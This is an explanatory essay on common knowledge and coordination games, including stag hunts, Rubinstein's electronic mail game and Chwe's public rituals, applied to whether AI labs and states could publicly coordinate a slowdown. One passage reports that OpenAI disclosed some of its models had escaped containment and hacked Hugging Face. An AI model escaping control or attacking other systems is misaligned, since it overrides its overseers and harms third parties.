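# Common knowledge and public statements in the AI race: when talk of restraint changes what rivals expect

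## What does it mean for restraint to be common knowledge?

In philosophy and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The concept matters in the "AI race", the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence, because the competitors act partly on guesses about one another. Racing means developing at full speed, while restraint means deliberately slowing down or stopping for the sake of safety. The competitors include frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also include states, above all the United States and China, which want the economic and military advantages of AI and can speed up or slow down the companies within their borders.

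Suppose each of five labs is training a model larger than its last. The head of each lab privately thinks that all five are going too fast and would gladly slow down if the other four did, but none has heard a rival say so. Each sees the other four hiring researchers, buying chips and releasing products, just as companies without any doubts would. All five agree about the danger and would prefer that they all slow down, but they press on because none of them knows that the others think the same.

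### Private, shared and common knowledge

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of group knowledge. A fact is private knowledge when some members of the group know it. It is shared knowledge when every member knows it, though they need not know that the others do. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the case of the five labs, the danger is shared knowledge, since each head is aware of it. The fact that all five heads are worried is not even shared knowledge, because no head knows that the other four are worried. Their second-order beliefs, meaning their beliefs about what other people believe, are wrong or missing.

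Hans Christian Andersen's tale of the emperor's new clothes illustrates the same gap. Swindlers sell an emperor a suit that fools supposedly cannot see. Every onlooker sees that he is undressed but keeps quiet, not knowing whether the others see a suit. Then a child cries out that the emperor has nothing on. The crowd learns nothing new about the emperor, but each person has now heard the remark and seen the others hear it, so the pretence ends.

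A public statement can teach people something even when each of them already knows it is true. *Common Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a puzzle. Two diners at a picnic, call them Ann and Ben, have barbecue sauce on their faces, and the others are clean. Each diner sees every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone messy has wiped her face. Ann already knew that someone was messy because she could see Ben, and Ben knew it because he could see Ann. But Ann did not know that Ben knew, because if her own face were clean, he would see only clean faces. After the announcement, she can reason that if she were clean, Ben would realise that he was the messy one and wipe his face at the first ring. He does not, so she wipes hers at the second ring, and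 Ben, reasoning the same way, wipes his. Without the announcement, neither could have worked this out, however often the bell rang. With three messy diners, everyone already knows that everyone knows someone is messy, and the announcement still adds knowledge one level further up.

Let E stand for "everyone knows that". A fact A is shared knowledge when E(A) is true, shared to depth two when E(E(A)) is true, and common knowledge when the statement stays true with any number of Es in front of A. The economist Robert Aumann gave the notion its standard mathematical form in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which defines an event as common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. A model known as the electronic mail game shows that two people never reach common knowledge by confirming messages back and forth.

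### Lewis on convention

The philosopher David Lewis came to the idea of common knowledge while trying to explain, in *Convention* (1969), how a population can settle on one way of doing things when another would have served as well. His examples, which Lepore and Stone discuss in *David Lewis on Convention*, include driving on the right or the left and resuming a dropped phone call, where the line stays busy if both people dial. In the Oberlin of Lewis's youth, whoever had placed the call redialled. Lewis also borrowed David Hume's example of two men in a rowboat who fall into the same rhythm without ever discussing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) credits Hume with the first systematic analysis of such unspoken arrangements.

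Lewis called situations of this kind coordination problems. People's interests mostly coincide in these problems, and there are at least two equilibria, or sets of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. On his account, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if it is common knowledge in the population that people follow it, that they expect one another to follow it, that it solves their coordination problem, and that some other regularity would have solved it too.

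As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lewis wrote of reasons to believe, which people may have without ever spelling them out, so his account does not require anyone to think infinitely many thoughts. He gave a finite set of conditions that generate all the levels at once. There must be some state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe holds. It must give everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it holds, and reason to believe the further fact in question. People must also share standards of reasoning and background information, and know that they share them.

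This last condition is hard for AI labs to meet. Suppose the five heads sign a statement that development should slow down. If one of them reads it as a promise and another as public relations, and each suspects that the others read it differently, then the signing is common knowledge but the intention to slow down is not. The difficulty is probably greater between states. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, singles out countries with different languages and cultural frames of reference as a case where mistakenly believing that the other side doesn't share one's concern could be especially damaging.

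Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" "unfortunate", since nothing in his conditions guarantees that what people commonly believe is true. Five labs could commonly believe that all five have slowed down while one of them has not. Verification, which lets rivals or third parties check that a lab keeps its promise, addresses this problem.

Cubitt and Sugden (2003) note in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* that scholars widely credit Lewis with first formulating common knowledge, although game theorists took the idea from others who developed it later and independently. The sociologist Morris Friedell had already worked out a mathematical version in a 1967 technical report.

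Racing resembles a convention in that each lab races because it expects the others to, and all of them could show restraint instead. But according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), the core idea that later work has kept from Lewis's account is that conventions are arbitrary solutions, like which side of the road to drive on. The choice between racing and restraint is not arbitrary to the five heads, who think restraint is better for everyone but dangerous to try alone.

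### The two-lab game

A small game makes this precise. Two labs each choose to restrain or race without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Each lab does best, with a payoff of 4, when both take their time over safety. If only one lab holds back, it gets 0, because it loses its position and the rival creates the risks anyway. The rival gets 3, because it gains a commercial lead but faces more danger than under joint restraint. If both race, each gets 2.

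The game has two equilibria in which neither lab randomizes, one where both restrain and one where both race. If both restrain, a lab that switches to racing sees its payoff drop from 4 to 3. If both race, a lab that switches to restraint drops from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. Restraint is each lab's best choice if it is confident enough that the other will restrain too.

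How confident is enough? Let p be the probability that Lab A gives to Lab B's restraining. Askell and colleagues state the general condition. Call the payoff from joint restraint a, from restraining alone b, from racing alone c and from joint racing d. Restraint is then the better bet when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the numbers in the table, the expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. At p = 0.6, the head of Lab A expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so she races, even though she prefers joint restraint to every other outcome and thinks her rival is more likely than not to slow down. In the driving game, where matching choices give each driver 1 and clashing choices give 0, the threshold is only 1/2.

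The more labs there are, the more confident each must be that any given rival will slow down. Suppose a lab has four rivals, one racer among them is enough to spoil restraint, and the lab gives each of them, independently, a 90 percent chance of slowing down. The chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, just short of the threshold. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the four rivals were all responding to the same event, and each knew that the others were, their choices would tend to move together and the joint probability could be far higher.

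The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Solving the inequality for p gives (d − b) / ((d − b) + (a − c)), which is the loss from restraining alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from joining a rival who restrains. Besides trust in the other party, Askell and colleagues list four ways to make cooperation more attractive: a higher value for mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller prize for defecting alone and a worse outcome when everybody defects. In this table, a one-point change of any of these kinds lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

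If the payoff from racing alone were 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would be better only if 4p > 2 + 3p, which requires p to be greater than 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a lab certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each lab's best choice whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both restrained. No level of knowledge about the rival's intentions changes either lab's best choice.

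A standard reply is that rivals who meet repeatedly can punish a defector later. Askell and colleagues accept this, and say that repetition may give a prisoner's dilemma a payoff structure closer to that of a stag hunt. But they add that if AI progress is very fast, the contest may be more like a game played once, with no later rounds in which to retaliate.

So it matters a great deal which version of the game the labs are in, and they may not know this about each other. Each of the five heads has the payoffs in the first table, but she cannot rule out a rival for whom racing alone is worth 5. It would help her to learn that the others share her doubts, but even common knowledge of that would leave both equilibria of the first table standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the example of two spouses, Liz and Robert, who are searching for each other in a department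 store with four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there, which depends on whether she expects him to, and so on without end. Knowing that they both want to meet does not tell either of them which floor to choose, but common knowledge that they will go to the second floor does. Restraint is common knowledge, in the sense that would end the race in the first table, when it is common knowledge that the labs *will* restrain themselves, not just that they would like to.

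### Why ceremonies and broadcasts work

*Rational Ritual*, by the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001), uses an example to show how a group can get from the bad equilibrium to the good one. Suppose you and I are co-workers, separated by the crowd on a packed bus, and an acquaintance on the pavement shouts to us to come for a drink. Each of us wants to go only if the other does. If I don't know whether you heard, I stay on. If I see you look up but doubt that you saw me, I still stay on, since you may think I missed the shout. If our eyes meet as she shouts, we both get off.

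Chwe argues that public ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts create common knowledge in large groups, as eye contact does between two people. Each person receives the message and sees, or can infer, that the others are receiving it. Chwe uses the crowds to explain royal progresses, the journeys of monarchs through their territories, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had explained by the sacred meanings they displayed. Each onlooker saw the other onlookers and knew that people further along the route would see the same thing. It was useful for subjects to see one another watching because people are more willing to obey a ruler whom others obey. The same distinction applies to email. When all recipients are in the copy line, they know who else received the message, but when they are all in blind copy, they don't.

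His evidence is mostly reinterpretation of this kind, and several of the cases could be explained in other ways. Ceremonies also stir emotions, for example, as Chwe acknowledges. His most quantitative evidence concerns television advertising. Apple introduced the Macintosh with an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer was incompatible with others on the market, so it was worth buying only if many people bought it. Chwe found that popular programmes could charge advertisers more per viewer, and that companies selling products of this sort tended to pay the premium. These data are observational, but they are what one would expect if advertisers were paying for viewers to know that others were watching.

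Chwe's later summary, *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015), adds a case closer to restraint. According to the political scientist Gerry Mackie, footbinding persisted in China for over 1,000 years because a family that stopped alone would have struggled to marry off its daughter. It ended within a generation, after societies formed whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge made the new norm known, and its second half also supplied husbands, which made it easier to be among the first to stop. In the terms of the two-lab table, the pledge raised both p and the 0. One cannot tell from this case how much the publicity would have achieved without the husbands.

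Some readers object that real people do not reason through layers of "I know that she knows". Lewis's reasons to believe are one reply, and Bolander and colleagues offer another from an experiment. They had 802 people play a game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. The colleagues want to meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00; otherwise both should go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 cannot rule out that the other will arrive at 9:00, so the office is the safe choice. It is then also the safe choice at 8:40, since the other may have arrived at 8:50, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier time. But the players headed for the canteen with very little shared knowledge, despite heavy penalties for a mismatch. People seem to treat a few levels of shared knowledge as if they were common knowledge. For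 labs, this might mean that an imperfectly public statement is enough to get some of them to slow down, and also that some would slow down alone. It is hard to say how far a finding about online workers and students choosing between a canteen and an office applies to company boards.

A public signal is a message that all parties receive and can see one another receiving. Cheap talk is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and that binds nobody. An open letter on a website is generally both. A private assurance from one chief executive to another is cheap talk but not public, while a statute that a parliament passes in open session is public but binding.

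Chwe confines his argument to coordination problems. Where each person would rather free-ride whatever the others do, he says, publicity does not give them a reason to cooperate, and the remedy has to change what people want, for instance through legal or social sanctions. But he adds that sanctions raise their own coordination problem, because people usually want to take part in punishing only if others do too. If the labs face a free-rider problem, the governments that would have to enforce a limit face a coordination problem, because each one's willingness to enforce it depends on what it expects the others to do.

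## Why can a race go on when the people in it doubt it?

In the two-lab game, a lab holds back only if p, its estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back too, is above 2/3. Doubts that the rival keeps to itself don't raise p, so two equally worried lab heads can each put it well below 2/3 and keep racing.

With four labs the bar is higher. Suppose restraint pays only if all three of the others restrain as well. A lab that restrains gets 4 in that case and 0 in any other. A lab that races gets 3 if the other three all restrain and 2 otherwise. Let q be the chance that the lab gives each rival of restraining, and treat the three chances as independent. All three rivals then restrain with probability q³, so restraint is the better choice when

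4q³ > 3q³ + 2(1 − q³).

A lab would hold back only if q³ > 2/3, where q is the chance it gives each of its three rivals of restraint, so q must be above about 0.874. A lab that gave each rival an 80 percent chance of restraint would still race, because the chance that all three restrain would be only 51 percent.

When the heads' doubts are private, there is a limit on q, the chance each head gives that any one rival will restrain. Suppose all four heads are worried, but each thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that any given rival is worried too, and assumes that an unworried lab will race. Then q cannot exceed 0.6, even if each head is certain that every worried lab will restrain, and q³, the chance that all three rivals restrain, cannot exceed 0.216. At those limits, a head expects a payoff of 0.86 from restraint and 2.22 from racing. If the four heads learned that all of them were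 worried, q could be as high as 1. But it might not rise, because a worried head who expects the others to race will race as well.

People often say that the race is inevitable, which in this game amounts to saying that q is low. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes a version of this claim from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If all four labs believe such a claim, they all race and it comes true, although it would have been false if they had all believed the opposite. Askell and colleagues warn that needlessly adversarial rhetoric about AI development can be self-fulfilling in this way, as can treating companies as if they cared only about profit. The claim may also be true regardless of expectations, if one of the rivals would race whatever the others did.

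Bessent added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". On that view, the payoff for restraining alone is far below the 0 in the table. If it were −10, the chance that all three rivals restrain would have to exceed 12/13 instead of 2/3, and q would have to exceed 0.974. A government that holds this view needs to be almost certain that its rivals will restrain before it slows down.

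### Doubt inside the labs

Some heads of labs have said publicly that they would go slower if others did. In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the same meeting that he would also like more time, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both men preferred the 4 in the table but did not expect to get it.

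By September the statements were blunter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Coxon said many of his colleagues privately feared this. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said the same of many researchers.

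Coxon's colleagues seem to have learned little about one another from his resignation. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, quote a group chat of Anthropic staff that The New York Times had seen. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. "It's just public-facing now." A longer version of the report, The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), describes similar talk across companies. After OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too fast.

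Among researchers who talk to one another, the doubt was already shared knowledge and probably close to common knowledge. But these researchers do not decide how fast a company trains its next model, and the executives who do had other obstacles. Two people told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters, describes deep distrust between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If two people distrust each other, learning that both are worried raises p only a little.

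The reports of late November concern the strongest unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release the models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

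This is decent evidence that serious doubt exists inside both companies, but poor evidence of how common that doubt is. The sources are anonymous, they chose to speak to a reporter, and "many" is too vague to give a proportion. Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, at a time when those executives were publicly warning about the same risks. This bears on second-order beliefs. Either the staff misjudged what their bosses believed, or they judged it correctly and gave the public warnings little weight.

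### Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not, as with the onlookers in the emperor's crowd. It often results from what the economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), called preference falsification, which is misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. Each person who hides a view makes it look rarer than it is, which gives the next person a reason to hide it too.

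Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. In his argument, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before they will. For example, ten employees might all want their company to slow down. One will speak up regardless, and the others have thresholds of 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first employee speaks and nobody follows. But if one of the two employees with a threshold of 2 were slightly bolder and needed only one colleague to speak first, she would speak too, which would bring in the next, and so on until nine of the ten had spoken. The private opinions are the same in both cases, and an observer who saw only the public behaviour could not have told the two companies apart beforehand.

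The best-known experiment on correcting such a mistake comes from Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands the final word on whether their wives worked. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of about 30. Each man stated privately whether he thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in his session agreed, with a reward for accuracy. About 87 percent supported letting women work, and roughly three quarters of the men underestimated that support.

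The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. When the researchers contacted the men again three to five months later, about 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. About 6 percent of the informed men's wives had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent of the others. The difference in employment was small enough to be due to chance.

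The experiment shows that learning one true number about other people's opinions can change what people do, even when acting has drawbacks. The husbands' problem is easier than the labs' in two ways. A husband who signs his wife up risks his neighbours' disapproval, and learning that they approve removes most of that risk. He does not need them to send their own wives to work, whereas a lab that slows down needs its rivals to slow down too, so learning that they approve of restraint solves only part of its problem. The husbands also could not check later whether the others still held the views they had reported, and had little reason to care, but a lab would care a great deal.

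No published survey seems to have asked AI staff what they think their colleagues believe. An inexpensive study modelled on the Saudi one could ask employees at several labs whether they favour a coordinated slowdown, have them guess the share who do at their own company and at each rival, and publish both figures. Guesses well below the true share would suggest pluralistic ignorance among staff. Guesses could also be too high, because in a company where worrying about AI is the respected opinion, some staff may exaggerate their worry and hide their enthusiasm.

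### When expectations decide the outcome

The payoffs in the tables are assumptions. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh derive theirs from a model of two firms that race, earn profits and risk disaster over time. They finished their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), after several lab chiefs had called for a slower pace. The model describes the state of the race by the capability of each firm's technology and a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually exceed it.

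Disaster can strike once the leading firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or rate of disaster per unit of time, never falls as the firm moves further above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold. If both pace, meaning that they advance at the same speed as safety, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any risk. Per unit of initial profit, this is worth

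1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the firms now face a hazard. With a constant hazard λ, racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Of the two, joint racing is worth more when λ < (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

This comparison gives the lower of two cutoffs. A firm that races from the threshold can never fall behind, because no rival can go faster than speed 1, so it gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does. Below the lower cutoff, this guaranteed value is higher than the value of joint pacing, so pacing breaks down even between firms that are certain of each other.

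The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm with a small lead over a rival that will race regardless. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Above the cutoff, avoiding the hazard is worth more than the growth, so the leader gains by slowing for a while even if it is sure the rival won't follow. Everyone racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

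With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Which is an equilibrium? | Do expectations about the rival decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | No, racing pays more in any case |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Yes |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | No, a leader gains by slowing even against a racer |

The middle region has width (1 − g)β, the harm each firm spares the other when both slow down. A firm gets this benefit only if its rival slows too, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

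In one example from the paper, the effective hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and one firm has a small lead and sits exactly on the threshold. If the leader races, it gets 0.3448 per unit of initial profit. If it slows down and the rival races on after catching up, it gets 0.3396, so slowing down alone is a mistake. But if the rival also paces once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the leader puts the chance that the rival will pace above roughly 17 percent. That is much lower than the 2/3 in the table, because here the leader can watch what the rival does and resume racing. Fudenberg and Koh do not model this uncertainty about the rival, and they chose the numbers for illustration, so the 17 percent is not an estimate for real labs.

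Two of their other results show limits on what expectations can do, even in the middle region. If safety has fallen far enough behind, the leader races forever under both strategies, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth while existing systems remained dangerous. Progress in safety research also does not remove the racing equilibrium. In a version where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, everyone racing is still an equilibrium for low enough risk, even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

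Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's progress becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk. A firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can react. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers unchanged, joint pacing is worth 0.400 and joint racing 0.345. By their formulas, a firm that secretly races gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once and 0.417 if its rival never notices. Both firms can sustain pacing if the delay is short enough. If it is long, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm prefers to cheat, although both would rather pace together than race together.

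The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, whereas real labs disagree about it. It also assumes that the firms count a disaster only as lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

### The case that it is a prisoner's dilemma

The pressure not to slow down alone fits an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma, which many commentators think the race already is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls it the "classic" case because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, likewise refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Both descriptions are accurate as far as they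 go, but neither covers what a lab would do if it knew that all the others were holding back, which is where the two games differ.

The same gap appears in the argument over a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant domain. Critics object that if the United States stopped alone, it would hand China an enormous advantage. That is a good argument against stopping alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two self-interested states that can each pause or race. A state that races against a paused rival is more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which is ruinous for both. A safe win is worth 1, the loser gets less, depending on how much the winner's lead is worth, and C is the cost of losing control on the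 same scale.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas put the thresholds for C at about 1.6 and 8.9 when two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Each state races whatever the other does if C is below 1.6, and pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 percent, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

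In this model, governments can also race because neither knows about the other's doubts. Suppose both put C at 5, but each believes that the other puts it at 1. Each then expects its rival to race regardless, and at C = 5 the best reply to a rival that races is to race. Both race, although a mutual pause would be stable if each knew how the other saw the danger.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost is rising, so a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence for this is weaker. They cite opinion polls, expert letters and new government institutes, which show concern but not how a government would weigh that concern against losing to a rival. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

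The stronger argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma rests on money and who makes the decisions. If every other lab paused, the one that kept going could take their customers and investors. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that might value it at 2 trillion dollars, while OpenAI needed funding to pay for computing power, and each new capability could help justify the next investment. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent may well prefer joint restraint to racing alone, but a company that answers to its investors may not. Coxon's resignation and the November reports are evidence about what researchers want, and a company can race even if most of its researchers would rather it did not.

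If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, publicising everyone's doubts will not end it by itself. A statement could still help by building support for laws, penalties or inspections that make racing alone less attractive. Pacing the Frontier takes a similar approach. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but do not promise to slow down themselves.

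The labs may also have different payoffs. In the four-lab game, suppose three labs have the assurance payoffs, while the fourth would race even if it were certain the others would restrain. The three then earn 0 if they restrain. Suspecting that such a lab exists can be enough to make the others race. If each lab thinks each rival has a 15 percent chance of being that kind of lab, the chance that all three rivals would restrain is at most 0.85³, or 61 percent. That is below the 2/3 needed for restraint, so all four labs race, even if each would have restrained had it been confident that the others would.

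## Does it matter whether a message is public or merely reaches everyone?

A lab head who wants her rivals to know that she would slow down with them can write to each one or say so in public. The same message may reach the same people either way, but a well-known result in game theory implies that the private letters might achieve nothing, even if every rival receives, believes and confirms them. In experiments, making a message public usually helps, though less reliably than the theory suggests.

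### The electronic mail game

The result comes from *The Electronic Mail Game*, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989). Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which game it is. Her computer sends this information to the other player's computer, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive. Any message may get lost.

The example below keeps this structure but uses the payoffs of the two-lab game. Suppose a new kind of model has a 49 percent chance of being dangerous, the figure used in the worked version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If the danger is real, a lab should restrain only if it is more than 2/3 sure that its rival will. If there is no danger, racing is better whatever the rival does, and a lab that restrains against a racer gets 0 instead of 2.

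Only Lab A has the test that reveals the danger. If the test is positive, Lab A's computer emails Lab B's computer, which sends a confirmation. Lab A's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 percent chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. Each lab's head sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

1. Lab B's screen shows 0. Either there is no danger (51 percent) or there is danger and A's first message went astray (10 percent of 49 percent, or 4.9 percent). The chance of danger is therefore 4.9/55.9, about 9 percent, and B races.
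2. Lab A's screen shows 1. A knows about the danger but has heard nothing back. Either its message went astray (10 percent) or B received it and the reply went astray (10 percent of 90 percent, or 9 percent). The chance that B received it is 9/19, about 47 percent. If B did not, B is racing, by step 1. A can be at most 47 percent confident that B will restrain, so A races.
3. Lab B's screen shows 1. B knows about the danger and has replied, but has heard nothing more. Either its reply went astray or A's next message did, again with chances of 10 and 9 percent. If the reply went astray, A is racing, by step 2. B is also at most 47 percent confident, so B races.

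The same calculation applies whether the screens show 2 or 50. A head's last message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it. More reliable equipment doesn't help, because even with a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance that the last message arrived rises only to 49.7 percent, and it never reaches half. With 50 on both screens, each head knows about the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, yet neither slows down.

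The argument holds only if a leader must be at least 50 percent confident before slowing down. A leader who needs only 17 percent confidence, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, could slow down given a 47 percent chance that its rival had received the news.

It also requires both heads to reason through any number of steps. To conclude that she should race with 10 on her screen, the head of Lab A must follow twenty steps like those above and be certain that the head of Lab B will follow nineteen. If B's head thought that A's would restrain as soon as one confirmation arrived, the chain of reasoning would break, because B's head would know from A's next message that the confirmation had arrived and could then safely restrain too.

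Changing who sends the news has a similar effect. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way. Suppose a testing institute emails each lab separately, and each email again has a 10 percent chance of being lost. A lab that gets the email is 90 percent sure that its rival got it too. That is above 2/3, so restraint by every lab that hears the news is an equilibrium, as it would be for any failure rate below a third. The lab is also 90 percent sure that its rival is equally confident, which is probably as close to common knowledge as most real announcements come. Both labs racing is still an equilibrium too.

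Rubinstein's problem can also arise in meetings. *Faulty Communication* extends his result to more than two players who meet publicly in groups but never all together. Lab heads who meet at overlapping summits, dinners and industry forums might be in that position.

### Hot dogs and loudspeakers

Few people reason through twenty steps, so experiments are a better guide to how they respond to private and public news. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, had participants choose between working alone for a certain profit and joining a venture that could fail. In one scenario, a baker can make hot dog buns, which pays only if the butcher makes hot dogs. The price of hot dogs determines whether the venture is worthwhile. A messenger told one group only the price. A second group also learned that the butcher knew the price, and a third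 that the butcher knew that they knew it. A fourth group heard the price from a public loudspeaker.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10 percent of people with private knowledge chose to make the buns, compared with just under half in each of the two groups with shared knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) reports that, in this scenario and similar ones, people were more likely to coordinate after a public signal than after a series of one-way messages.

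The extra level of shared knowledge made little difference, which suggests that people were not counting levels. The big steps were from not knowing whether the other person had heard to knowing that they had, and from there to a public announcement. If the head of a lab expected her rival to behave like the people in the middle two groups, she would put p just below a half and race. That comparison is loose, because the bakery game had different payoffs. Bolander and colleagues also note in their review of these experiments that people's willingness to coordinate did not follow the payoffs in the way standard theory predicts.

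De Freitas, Huang and Pinker tested why publicity works. They gave people short stories in which two characters learn of an event, such as a car crash, either openly together or separately. Participants judged whether one character had reason to hold a belief with 18 layers of "she knows that I know". Such a belief is too complex to follow when spelled out, but 63.3 percent thought it was justified when the characters had seen the event together, compared with 23.3 percent when one character had learned of it without the other's knowledge. In a second study, which used cartoons, the figures were 89.5 percent for a public event and 17.5 percent for a private one.

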